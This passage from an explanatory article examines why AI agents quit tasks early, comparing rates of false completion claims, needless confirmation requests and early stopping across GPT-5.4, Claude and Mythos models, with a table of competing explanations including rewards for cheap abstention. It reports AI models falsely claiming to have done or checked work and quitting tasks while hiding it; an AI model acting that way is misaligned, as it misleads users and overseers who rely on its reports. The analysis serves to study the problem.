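| False claim to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

At these rates, someone who gets 20 replies a day from GPT-5.4 would see a false claim of completion about every 19 days and a needless request for confirmation about every nine months. So the model concealed giving up much more often than it handed work back in this way. But the figures exclude Codex, where many of the complaints about unfinished code arise, and they rely on another model's judgment.

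GPT-5.4 made 61% fewer needless requests than GPT-5.2. But OpenAI found that on a test of health conversations, GPT-5.4 also asked for much less context and did worse when information might be missing. A reward that discourages needless questions may also discourage necessary ones.

Anthropic's measures are closer to the work agents do. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a test called "Lazy investigation". Opus 4.8 made no mistakes on it, while Opus 4.7 had failed 25% of the time. Anthropic cautioned, however, that such tests are much simpler than real work. The company also screened 886 everyday Claude Code sessions that used a near-final version of Mythos 5. It found 16 cases, about one per 55 sessions, in which the model claimed to have done or checked work that it hadn't.

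According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 makes such claims less often than earlier models. It also declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.2 reportedly quit 63% of research tasks without running an experiment, which is the closest figure to a rate of early stopping. These figures can show that a model quits, but not that a reward taught it to, because none of them comes with the scores that similar stops received in training.

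### What each view predicts

| View | When the problem starts | Differences between models | Effect of prompts | Is quitting concentrated where it was rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap abstention | With a newly trained model | Large, even in one harness | Telling the agent to continue often works | Yes, but it may spread |
| Product settings | With a product update | The same model works well elsewhere | May make up for a bad setting | No |
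| Imitation of people | Present from release | Small if the training text is similar | Asking for a more formal format may help | No |
| User misjudgement | Complaints rise but logged failures don't | None needed | No better than trying again | No |
| Too little reward for stopping | With a newly trained model | Persistent models bluff more | An exit option brings more honest reports | Only false reports that the grader accepted |

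Timing is most useful when the model hasn't changed, because a sudden rise in logged failures then suggests that the product is the cause. Timing can't show which of the two views about rewards is right, because under either one the problem would arrive with a new model. To decide between them, an investigator needs to know whether the agent admits that work is missing.

If a new prompt cures an agent's laziness, that doesn't show that the product's original instructions caused it. OpenAI used instructions to reduce GPT-4o's flattery before it restored the old version, and to stop Codex from mentioning goblins, but it blamed training for both habits.

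Differences between models in one harness do point to the models, but not to the reward in particular.

The last column would be the most informative, but filling it in requires the developer's records. For each broad type of task, the developer could report the average score for stopping, the average score for trying and how often the model succeeded when it tried, without publishing the training tasks themselves.
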